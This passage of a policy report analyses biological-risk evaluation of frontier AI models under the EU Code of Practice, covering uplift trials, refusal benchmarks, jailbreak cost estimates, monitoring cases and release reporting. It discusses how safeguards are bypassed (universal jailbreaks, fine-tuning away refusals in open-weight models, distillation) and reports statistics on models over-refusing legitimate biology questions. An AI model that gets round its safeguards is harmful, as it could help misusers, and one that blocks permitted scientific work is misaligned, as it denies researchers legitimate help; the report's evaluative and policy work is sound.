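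Anthropic has continued to run such trials with more experienced people. With Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with PhD-level training reportedly scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task as with the internet alone. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a provider's report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview covers two trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. Participants with the model reportedly earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet.

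*Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the card, also counts critical failures, which are errors serious enough to make a protocol fail. Participants made 4.3 on average with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, the graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, which suggests that these trials can't reliably rank models of similar ability.

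Outside groups have also tested novices at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 could program and usually did one long task each. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

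The study's headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of giving a right answer. The ratio of their accuracies is closer to 3.5. The table lists these trials alongside the two done in a laboratory, but omits Anthropic's earlier ones.

| Trial | Participants | What they did | With model | Internet only |
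|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished | 6.6% finished |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Three-day laboratory task | 3 of 5 at first attempt | 1 of 5 at first attempt |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and programming | About 17% correct | About 5% correct |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Biologists with PhDs | Written protocol | 0.64 of marks | 0.37 of marks |

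The second row is a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, with OpenAI's o1 model. If the model had made no difference, chance would produce a gap in its favour at least as large as the one observed about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should aim to observe in detail how a model helps, because people vary too much for formal significance tests. That makes sense with ten people, but a regulator deciding whether a model crossed a threshold also needs an estimate of the effect's size.

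Nobody seems to have published results yet from a laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model. The evidence on current models comes from written tasks, which providers run in different ways. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, gives differing baselines and methods as one reason regulators can't easily compare companies' results.

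### Why written trials find more uplift

In a written test, participants can submit a model's answer almost unchanged. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model alone often outperformed the novices it was helping. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, it scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. In a laboratory, however, participants have to carry out the advice themselves, with equipment the model may not have encountered. During preparations for the Los Alamos pilot, a version of ChatGPT that could process video and sound frequently told volunteers to press a red button that did not exist.

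The choice of questions also widens the gap. The Virology Capabilities Test excludes questions that non-experts had solved with a web search, so novices with only the internet were bound to do badly on it. They scored 5%, against 28% for novices with models. The only test in the study where models gave no advantage was a long virology task for which the organisers had given participants the key scientific paper. People without AI scored 58% on it, and people with AI scored 53%. An actor who already has good instructions may likewise gain less from a model.

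Scoring also affects how much information a study yields. Experts can give a written protocol partial credit, so each participant adds information even if nobody writes a perfect one. A laboratory procedure with several steps fails if any step fails, and all the evidence on Hong and colleagues' main measure came from nine successes.

The participants and models differed too. Biologists with PhDs can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, while 40% of the novices given models in the eight-week trial never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The 2026 written trial also used a much newer model. So the results don't contradict each other, and Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical task, 0.74 to 2.62, contains the 1.97 that Anthropic reportedly found for experts with Opus 4.5. For a risk model, the written trials are better evidence about the planning stages, and the laboratory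 trials are better evidence about the hands-on stages.

### Too slow for a release

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and participants got access to it on day 28. By June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The trial by Hong and colleagues was still the only large laboratory trial, and it had tested models from the previous summer.

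The timing also conflicts with the Code. Eight weeks of laboratory sessions take 40 business days, twice the 20 that the Code gives as appropriate for most evaluations, and recruitment, approvals, pilot runs and analysis add more time. A provider would have to freeze its model for half a year to get a full laboratory result before release, and no provider is likely to do that voluntarily.

A standing panel would remove some of the delay. The AI Office or a contractor could recruit novices, train them in safety and get approval for a fixed protocol before any model is ready. The sessions would still take just as long. Each member could also take part only once, because someone who has spent weeks growing cells no longer represents a novice. At 150 people per trial and four models a year, the panel would need 600 new members every year.

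Shorter proxies save more time. A task that about half the comparison group can finish in a few days needs far fewer people, as the cell culture row in the table above shows. It would fit within 20 business days if the panel and laboratory were ready. But uplift on one task doesn't reliably predict uplift on another. In the eight-week trial, the models helped most with growing cells and apparently not at all with finishing the DNA task. A short proxy should therefore copy the stage where the actor is likely to struggle according to the risk model, even if another would be easier to test.

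Providers can also carry over a result from an earlier model, which is reasonable when the new model is no more capable than the tested one. Anthropic (2026) took a similar approach with Claude Opus 4.8, which it found did not advance beyond the stronger Mythos Preview. If the new model is more capable, the provider needs a margin for the improvement, and the existing trial leaves little room for one. In the invented attack from the discussion of risk models, the chance of completing stage 2 was 0.2 without AI and the limit was 0.4. Multiplying 0.2 by Hong and colleagues' central estimate of 1.42 gives 0.28, which is within the limit. Multiplying it by the top of their interval, 2.62, gives 0.52, which exceeds the limit even before any allowance for a year's progress in the models.

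The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests giving a new model the questions that novices asked in an old trial, as a cheaper check. Evaluators could do this in days and see whether the advice that misled people has improved. But they couldn't see what would have happened next, because a participant who got a better first answer would have asked a different second question.

The most workable arrangement is probably to run large laboratory trials on a fixed cycle, regardless of release dates, and use them to calibrate the quick tests. Each trial would show how well the short proxies and replayed questions had predicted what people could do in the laboratory. Before a release, the provider would run only the quick tests and apply a margin based on their past errors. Active Site also argues for repeating trials regularly and wants to extend the method to people with more training and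 to chemistry.

The obstacle is money. Participants in the eight-week trial attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours. At an assumed €20 an hour, their pay alone would come to €450,000, or three-quarters of what Lot 1 seems to provide in a year. Paying participants in a trial large enough to detect a doubling from 6.6% would cost about €1.9 million, slightly more than the whole reported Lot 1 budget. The AI Office would need to share the cost with providers or other governments' institutes, or find separate funding.

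## Testing the safeguards

Benchmarks and uplift trials estimate what a model could do for an attacker who gets its full help. Under the Code, a signatory judges the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place. It may therefore release a model with dangerous capabilities if it can show that the safeguards keep those capabilities from the attackers in its risk scenarios.

In the invented attack from the discussion of risk models, the model raised the chance of completing stage 2 from 0.2 to 0.5, and a cautious provider wanted to stay at or below 0.3. If one attacker in three gets past the safeguards, the average chance is

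1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.3,

so the safeguards would have to stop at least two attackers in three. In practice they would have to stop more, because people who can defeat safeguards are probably also better at the other stages.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared four companies' statements on biological risk. It found that Anthropic and OpenAI gave decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, Google DeepMind gave almost no information, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining them.

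### The layers

Some safeguards are part of the model. A developer can leave hazardous texts out of the training data, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Filters outside the model check each request and answer and block those that look dangerous. Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, often after the model has answered. Access limits determine who can use the model, for example by country or institution. Anthropic also lists a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who report weaknesses) and a rapid response process among its measures.

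The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) does not recommend a best combination of safeguards, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to attack. Combining layers helps most when they fail on different requests. If a filter misses 5% of harmful requests, monitoring misses 20%, and the failures are independent, 1% get past both. If both layers rely on the same classifier, they may miss the same requests, and close to 5% could get through. Evaluators therefore need to test the layers together as well as separately.

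### How often a model refuses

The simplest measures are the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop and the share of legitimate ones that they wrongly block. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 52 models. The SecureBio team had 15 specialists write 398 requests that a model should refuse when they come from ordinary users and 144 that it should answer, some of them deliberately close to the boundary between the two. The team sent each request to each model ten times.

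Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the harmful requests, while the most permissive model refused 5.6%. Three models from Mistral AI, which has signed the Code, refused about 10%. These low rates don't prove that Mistral breached the Code, because a model needs strong safeguards only if it is capable enough to be dangerous. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless requests, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and the harmless requests it refused were mostly on subjects close to harmful ones.

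These averages do not show a serious gap in one subject, which the team has not named for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it, and it accounted for 42% to 45% of the harmful requests that the four most cautious models answered.

The scores also went out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% and GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. Gemini still answered almost all the harmless requests, so a provider can sometimes improve one rate without worsening the other.

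BioTIER uses single, plainly worded requests, so it can't show how well a model's safeguards would resist someone determined to defeat them. It also doesn't check whether the answers are correct. Several AI companies helped pay for its development, though the team reports that funders had no part in the design or analysis.

Other tests have found higher rates of wrongful blocking. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), two safeguards blocked harmful requests more often than matched harmless ones, but neither met a preset limit of blocking at most 20% of harmless requests. The results were compatible with wrongful blocking rates of up to 51.8% and 40.9%. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused ordinary medical exam questions and routine diagnoses of inherited disease at rates well above Anthropic's reported average of under 5%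 of sessions. The researchers couldn't tell from outside whether Anthropic's biology filter caused the refusals.

### Many scientists, few misusers

Suppose 100,000 scientists and 10 people planning harm each send a model one request about biology. The table shows how two hypothetical filters would handle these requests on average.

| | Moderate filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 95% | 99% |
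| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 2% | 10% |
| Scientists blocked | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Misusers blocked | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Misusers who get an answer | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Misusers as a share of everyone blocked | 0.5% | 0.1% |

With either filter, more than 99% of the people blocked are scientists. A provider that closed accounts after a single block would shut out about 210 scientists for every misuser, even with the moderate filter. The strict filter lets through a fifth as many misusers but blocks 8,000 more scientists. Whether the strict filter is worth using depends on how much harm one misuser could do, and that estimate has to come from the risk model.

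The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of requests. If the moderate filter's errors were random, a scientist who sent 50 requests would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of at least one wrong block. A misuser who sent 20 harmful requests would have the same chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one answer. But the scientist would have about one request in 50 blocked, and the misuser about 19 in 20. The filter checks only one request at a time, but monitoring each account's requests together could easily tell the two users apart.

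### Effort and repair time

Evaluators also measure how much skilled work it takes to defeat the safeguards. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) expresses this work as the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model and subject. A universal jailbreak is one approach that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. Testers defeated some defences quickly and cheaply, but others held up well.

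Where the testers found no universal jailbreak, the leaderboard gives a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one. This bound can be well below what the testers spent. If 300 independent attempts at €100 each all fail, the true success rate could still be 1%, because at that rate 300 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300). A success would then cost €10,000 on average, a third of the €30,000 the testers spent. The bound also applies only to attackers who search the way the testers did, and it doesn't measure how much expertise the work needs.

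No safeguard is perfect, so evaluators need to know how quickly a provider notices and fixes failures. If a provider takes 30 days to notice a weakness and 5 to fix it, better monitoring could save weeks, while faster engineering would save at most 5 days. An evaluator could measure both periods in a drill agreed with the provider, using test accounts that the monitoring staff don't know about. Outsiders also need a way to report problems. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, government officials who doubted the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable after its public release had to improvise, passing on their concerns informally.

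### The Code's rule and GovAI's proposal

Under Appendix 3.3 of the Code, the more a signatory's decision to accept the risk depends on particular safeguards, the more broadly and deeply it must test them, including against people trying to defeat them. The tests must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether people could get round them or switch them off, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. In the opening principles of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories also recognise the importance of assessing safeguards continuously.

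The appendix sets no pass mark and no common format. One provider could report a refusal rate on its own questions while another reported the hours its testers spent, and the AI Office couldn't compare the two. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, tries to address this with seven recommendations. The report gives its authors' own views and has not had formal peer review.

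Its first two recommendations would make companies' results comparable. Providers would report their scores on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with how often they wrongly block harmless requests. They would also report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs after a bypass. BioTIER's anonymous subject supports the case for a breakdown by category, because a provider could report blocking 95% of dangerous requests overall and still answer almost every request in one dangerous category.

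The third recommendation is to assess the model in each major form the provider offers. A provider may sell the same model through a chatbot, an API and another firm's cloud service, with different safeguards on each. If one of these services keeps no record of customers' conversations, the provider can't review them afterwards, so evaluators can learn little about that service from the chatbot's monitoring results.

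Two more recommendations concern how safeguards change over time. Under the first, a provider would specify how its safeguard requirements rise as a model gives more uplift, even within a single capability tier. Otherwise, a model that barely reached a tier could have the same protection as one that almost reached the next. Under the second, the provider would specify how it reassesses the safeguards after new findings. As the July changes in refusal rates show, a result from before release may be wrong within weeks.

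The last two recommendations are trusted access programmes, which relax the safeguards for vetted researchers, and extra oversight to compensate.

GovAI acknowledges that today's evaluations largely cover model-level safeguards and leave out parts of the wider system, including access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a framework for testing the whole system and combining the results into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether protection is adequate against a given type of attacker. A single level would be easy for the AI Office to use, but if strong filters could offset weak identity checks, it would hide the weakness an attacker would look for. Setting a minimum for each layer of safeguards would avoid this.

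A shared standard could also encourage providers to train for the benchmark. Marshall and colleagues withhold some of BioTIER's questions to detect this. Measurement also can't settle how strict the safeguards should be. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test that pairs routine research tasks with ones that conceal a hazard, argues that no single pattern of refusals is correct, because the acceptable level of risk depends on human values. The AI Office could adopt GovAI's reporting format fairly soon, but it would have to choose the pass mark itself. It would also need equivalent tests for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, which GovAI's proposal doesn't cover.

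### What monitoring caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, overstates the evidence.

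In the first case, a filter blocked requests for help with a grant application to enhance a virus. Anthropic investigated because the application looked civilian but a military institute was to do the work. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu. Filters on the stronger models confined this work to Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged that Claude had given mainly clerical help.

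The filters did not stop the other three cases. In one, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was on how certain viruses disable immune defences, and its stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, studied largely for medical purposes. Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, so the filter let most of this work through. In one of these two cases, the researcher had asked Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. The researcher might have been concealing the nature of the work or taking ordinary care with unpublished research.

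Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, which was much easier to prove than intent to cause harm. But someone doing the same research in a supported country would not have broken that rule.

The cases are good evidence that monitoring can find activity that filters miss. They can't show how much monitoring misses, because Anthropic chose the examples and knows only about the activity it detected. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

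### Trusted access

Anthropic concluded that a filter can't both allow beneficial research and prevent harm when the two look alike, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* also describes a plan to give access to institutions with suitable expertise, governance and safeguards. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk, with criteria for legitimate users and guidance on verifying them. NTI argues that managed access also gives providers a basis for overseeing how people use their tools.

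Marshall and colleagues suggest opening some dual-use subjects to verified scientists at institutions with proper oversight, while refusing the most dangerous requests from almost everyone. They warn that users may share their login details, impostors may pass the checks, institutions differ in how well they supervise research, and an identity check can't establish intent. The researchers in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, so requiring proof of a university post would not have excluded them.

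These programmes need their own assessment because a refusal rate for the public version doesn't apply to users who get a less restricted one. If a programme has 5,000 members and one account in 1,000 is used by someone who misuses it, there are five misusers, ten times as many as got past the moderate filter in the example above. Evaluators should test what the relaxed version will do, how many unsuitable applicants pass the vetting, and how soon the provider notices a shared account. They should also count the qualified scientists the programme turns away, since a rule that favours well-known institutions could exclude researchers at small ones.

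### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards depend on the provider running the model on its own servers. Once the provider publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own computers without the provider's filters, monitoring or access limits, and the provider can no longer fix those copies. Only the safeguards built into the model remain, and further training can remove its refusals. In BioTIER, the most cautious open-weight model refused only 47.1% of the harmful requests before any tampering.

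Leaving hazardous material out of the training data should protect a model for longer than training it to refuse, because the model then contains less hazardous information. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also lists weight-locking among the ways developers have tried to stop people from recovering hazardous capabilities through further training. A provider that relies on either safeguard would have to let skilled people try to restore the missing capabilities, test the resulting model, and leave a safety margin for later improvements in restoration techniques.

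Capabilities can also spread from a model whose weights stay private. Anthropic reports that other companies have trained models on Claude's answers without permission, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to those models. Permissive models also make other models' safeguards less effective, because someone refused by one model can ask another. The most permissive model in BioTIER answered 379 of the 398 harmful requests, though a less capable model may give worse answers.

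Providers of open models that the AI Act classes as having systemic risk must still meet Article 55. In the hypothetical attack, the model raised the chance of success at stage 2 to 0.5, above the provider's limit of 0.3. The provider might still justify offering the model on its own servers behind strong safeguards. It could not justify publishing the weights on the same evidence, and a later recall order would not retrieve copies already downloaded.

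## Reporting the results and deciding on release

After testing, the provider decides whether to release the model and explains its decision to the AI Office in a confidential document, the Safety and Security Model Report. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory decides by its own criteria and must consider outside evaluators' results along with its own.

### From test results to a decision

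The provider first compares its results with its risk tiers, the thresholds it set in its safety framework. It then applies a safety margin and judges whether the CBRN risk and the model's overall systemic risk are acceptable. Both must be acceptable before the provider may develop the model further, use it internally or release it.

If a model has reached a tier, the decision on release depends on how well its safeguards work. The table uses the invented attack from earlier. In that example, the model raises the chance of completing stage 2 from 0.2 to 0.5, the limit is 0.4, and the provider acts at 0.3.

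| Attackers who get past the safeguards | Average chance at stage 2 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 0.23 | Acceptable |
| One in three | 0.30 | Acceptable, with nothing to spare |
| One in two | 0.35 | Not acceptable, because it uses up part of the margin |
| All | 0.50 | Not acceptable, because it exceeds the limit itself |

If the risk is unacceptable, or the provider can foresee that it soon will be, the provider must reduce it before proceeding. It may have to keep the model off the market, restrict who can use it, or recall a model it has already released. It must also add safeguards and go through the assessment again, starting with the risk scenarios.

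CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose how much risk to accept, but that setting the criteria in advance keeps them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. A signatory can still change its criteria by updating its framework, but it must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes an updated threshold, called CB-2, for help with new biological and chemical weapons. In September, Anthropic judged that two new models fell short of it. A new threshold may be stricter, looser or merely clearer, so the AI Office needs to read the changelog together with the test results.

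The Code doesn't specify who in the company makes the final decision. It presumes that responsibilities are clear enough if the executives who run research or products own the risk, while another executive, who runs neither, supports and monitors the risk work. A board committee oversees the process, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether it is adequate. The executive who monitors the risk therefore doesn't run the business that profits from a release, but the Code gives that executive no veto. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this division of roles, which it finds most in need of clarification, and offers providers a checklist.

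### What the Model Report must contain

The table groups the required contents and applies them to CBRN risk.

| Part | What the provider must give the AI Office |
|---|---|
| The model | Its abilities, its versions and how their safeguards differ, its system prompt, and the topics it should refuse |
| Reasons for going ahead | A detailed justification with the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, and how the provider reached the decision |
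| Evidence | Risk modelling and estimates, all relevant test results, how evaluators elicited and scored them, and comparisons with human baselines where they exist |
| Samples | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Protection | The safeguards and their limitations, the risk with safeguards compared with the fully elicited model, and security against theft |
| External evaluation | Available reports and the reasons for choosing the evaluator, or a justification for having none |
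| Outlook | Plans for developing the model over the next six months, and any changes that affect systemic risk more widely |

The conditions under which the justification would fail are useful only if somebody can check them. The provider in the example could write that its justification fails if more than one attacker in three gets past the safeguards, which its staff could test after release. A condition such as "the safeguards become ineffective" would be too vague to measure.

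Five samples show the AI Office what a test looks like but are too few to confirm a score. If graders had wrongly marked 10% of the answers, five random samples would include no wrongly marked answers about 59% of the time (0.9^5). With 30 samples, that chance falls to about 4%. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

The provider must include available reports from external evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. The evaluators still control the publication of their findings, and including a report doesn't mean the provider endorses it. The provider must also describe the access and resources it gave the evaluators, or have them send that information directly to the AI Office. If it used no external evaluator, it must show that one of the Code's two exceptions applied.

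The word "available" lets a provider submit its own report without the evaluator's if the evaluator is still writing it, as may happen when testing ends a week before release. The provider must still describe whether and how the evaluator's input affected its release decision, so the AI Office would know to ask for the missing report.

### When the report arrives and who can read it

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the provider places the model on the market. The provider can deliver it as late as release day.

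The provider can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must then send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and any wider changes in systemic risk. This report can leave out the detailed test results and the external evaluators' reports. Customers could therefore be using the model for up to three weeks before the AI Office receives most of the evidence for the provider's conclusion. The delay would matter most for a model that anyone can download.

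The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security laws require the provider to redact it. For example, a US company might have to black out the results of a classified test of nuclear risks, but it couldn't remove a virology score just because it was commercially sensitive. The AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what the AI Office receives.

The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive details. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny. Companies can publish more voluntarily. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI released an account of how its work fits the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. A general account can show how a company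 works, but readers need results for a particular model to judge its CBRN risk.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that safety also depends on choices such as when to stop testing and which result to treat as conclusive. She says providers don't have to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible. Her criticism is only partly right for signatories, who must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and their reasons for choosing particular methods, and show these to the AI Office on request. But the AI Office has to know what to ask for, and the public doesn't see what it receives.

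### Updates after release

A provider must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident or near miss, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the provider must finish the update and a new full assessment before it offers the changed version.

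A change to Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 shows how hard this rule can be to apply. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Suppose a filter had been blocking 10,000 requests a week, of which 50 were harmful. An 85% cut leaves 1,500 blocks. The filter would still stop all 50 harmful requests if the provider lifted only blocks on harmless ones, but it would stop only seven or eight if the provider lifted blocks at random.

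In the first case, the original justification probably still holds, and the provider may not need to update its report. In the second, the provider would need a new assessment before making the change. Outsiders can't tell from the 85% figure which case is closer to what Anthropic did, and they can't check whether the company updated its report because the report is confidential.

A provider must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Companies that release new top models every few months will rarely reach this deadline, because each new model needs its own report.

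### Serious incidents

Signatories also report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. After learning that its model's involvement led to an incident, a provider has two days to submit an initial report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The same deadlines apply if the provider only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was a cause.

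The five-day deadline matters for CBRN risk because it covers theft of a model's weights. The provider must send further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

These deadlines don't apply to most of the biological misuse that a provider is likely to discover, because it will usually find suspicious requests before anyone is harmed. The Code treats a situation that could have become a serious incident as a near miss. A near miss can be a reason to update the Model Report, but has no reporting deadline of its own. Anthropic didn't claim that anyone intended harm in the five research cases it described in September 2026, so it is debatable whether they count even as near misses.

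### What the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 shows

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's public *System Card* (2026) for the model is separate from the confidential Model Report, but the two can overlap because a signatory's Model Report may refer to other reports that the AI Office already has. In the card, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities.

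The table compares the Code's requirements with the card's executive summary, which is the part most people will read. Anthropic describes its evaluations in more detail later in the card.

| Model Report item | What the summary gives on chemical and biological risk | What a reader needs from the fuller documents |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tier | CB-1 but not CB-2 | How Anthropic assesses radiological and nuclear risks |
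| Justification | Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shares several of its disqualifying weaknesses | The size of the safety margin, and what would overturn the conclusion |
| Test results | A judgement across all the evaluations | Scores, human baselines, elicitation methods and samples |
| Safeguards | The same expanded biological safeguards as on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | How often they fail against skilled attackers |
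| External evaluation | No mention in the paragraph on these risks | Who tested for CBRN risk, if anyone, with what access and results |

The last row needs some care. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators that tested the model before release, and the card's summary mentions external testing when it discusses whether the model can speed up AI research. External evaluators may also have tested the model for CBRN risks, but neither passage shows that they did.

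Anthropic's argument about CB-2 depends heavily on comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but its *System Card* (2026) for that model says the company holds this judgement "with some uncertainty". The same uncertainty applies to Opus 5.5. The weaknesses the two models share are a good reason to think Opus 5.5 isn't far ahead of Mythos 5.1, but they are weaker evidence about how far both models are from the threshold.

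Comparing each model with its predecessor can also hide gradual progress. If five successive models each scored 8% higher than the last, every step would look modest, but the fifth would score 47% higher than the model before the series. A provider can avoid this by also comparing every model with the threshold and with one fixed older model.

It needs suitable tests to do so. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on LessWrong, found that Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026, three months before the release of Mythos 5.1. It urges the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more evaluations with people, and have outsiders assess the risk independently. Such an assessment would go further than most external evaluation, because the outsider would interpret the results as well as produce them.

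### When internal and external results disagree

Suppose the provider in the invented example runs a trial in which 27 of 100 people complete a safe stand-in for stage 2 with the model's help. An external evaluator runs the same trial, and 36 of 100 succeed. Only the evaluator's result is above the provider's action point of 0.3.

If both trials measured the same underlying rate, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six. Combining them would therefore be reasonable, and gives 63 successes out of 200, a rate of 0.315. That is still above 0.3, so the provider would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. It couldn't justify a release with its own trial alone.

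Combining results is wrong if the evaluators used different methods. Suppose an internal team concludes that a model can't design a certain experiment, but an external team gets it to do so with better prompts. Averaging their scores makes no sense, because the external team has shown that the model can design the experiment. The provider could reject that result only if it found a fault in the test, such as a wrong answer key, or if the external team tested a different version of the model from the one the provider plans to release.

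The Code doesn't provide a rule for settling such disputes. A signatory must take external results into account when it judges the risk, and must explain in the Model Report whether and how they affected its decision. It can disagree with an evaluator, but the AI Office will see the disagreement if the evaluator's report is available or the signatory describes the disagreement honestly.

A provider should not control the evaluator to prevent disagreement. The Code's glossary defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and being free from its control in reaching conclusions. It doesn't specify how much income from a provider counts as dependence, which is one reason the AI Office's planned scoring system matters.

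### Whether an evaluator can stop a release

An external evaluator can't stop a release under the Code. In its template for a safety framework, METR writes that external assessment ["may inform decisions"]. SecureBio has similarly complained that in the United States, companies often define the scope of testing themselves and nothing ensures they act on what evaluators find.

Key4biz's *Anthropic rilascia il primo modello approvato da soggetti esterni* explains that the testing of Opus 5.5 was neither a certification nor an independent authorisation to release, although its headline describes the model as the first approved by outsiders.

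Evaluators can still influence a release indirectly. A provider that ignores a serious warning gives the AI Office a reason to investigate. Evaluators may also be able to publish their findings if their contracts allow it. The Code has firmer rules for independent evaluators who get free access to a model after release to help monitor it. Signatories must not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing if the evaluators follow certain conditions, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

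A provider could also bind itself, for example by promising not to release a model while an evaluator's CBRN warning remains unresolved. That would give a small organisation a lot of power over a very valuable product, and the provider might respond by choosing a more lenient evaluator. An independent panel that reviewed disputed warnings within a fixed time would reduce that problem.

### GovAI's recommendations

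In its October 2026 report, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, GovAI argues that the current rules leave providers too much discretion. It makes three criticisms. Differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make evaluations hard to compare. Evaluations have mostly focused on the standard public version of a model and have covered other versions, such as those for trusted users, less consistently. Outsiders also have little information about how providers monitor biological risks and respond to new findings before and after release.

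The report makes nine recommendations and identifies five priority areas. The table compares those areas with the Code and gives examples of what each could add.

| GovAI's priority | What the Code already requires | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the risks of trusted access | A description of each version's safeguards and risks | Separate tests of the less restricted version and of the vetting |
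| Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk | General monitoring and serious-incident reports | A procedure for warning signs that appear before anyone comes to harm |
| Report how well safeguards perform and resist misuse | Tests of safeguards and a description of their limits | Results that the AI Office can compare across companies |
| Link capability thresholds to named responses | A high-level description of the safeguards for each tier | A specific action that follows once a model reaches the threshold |
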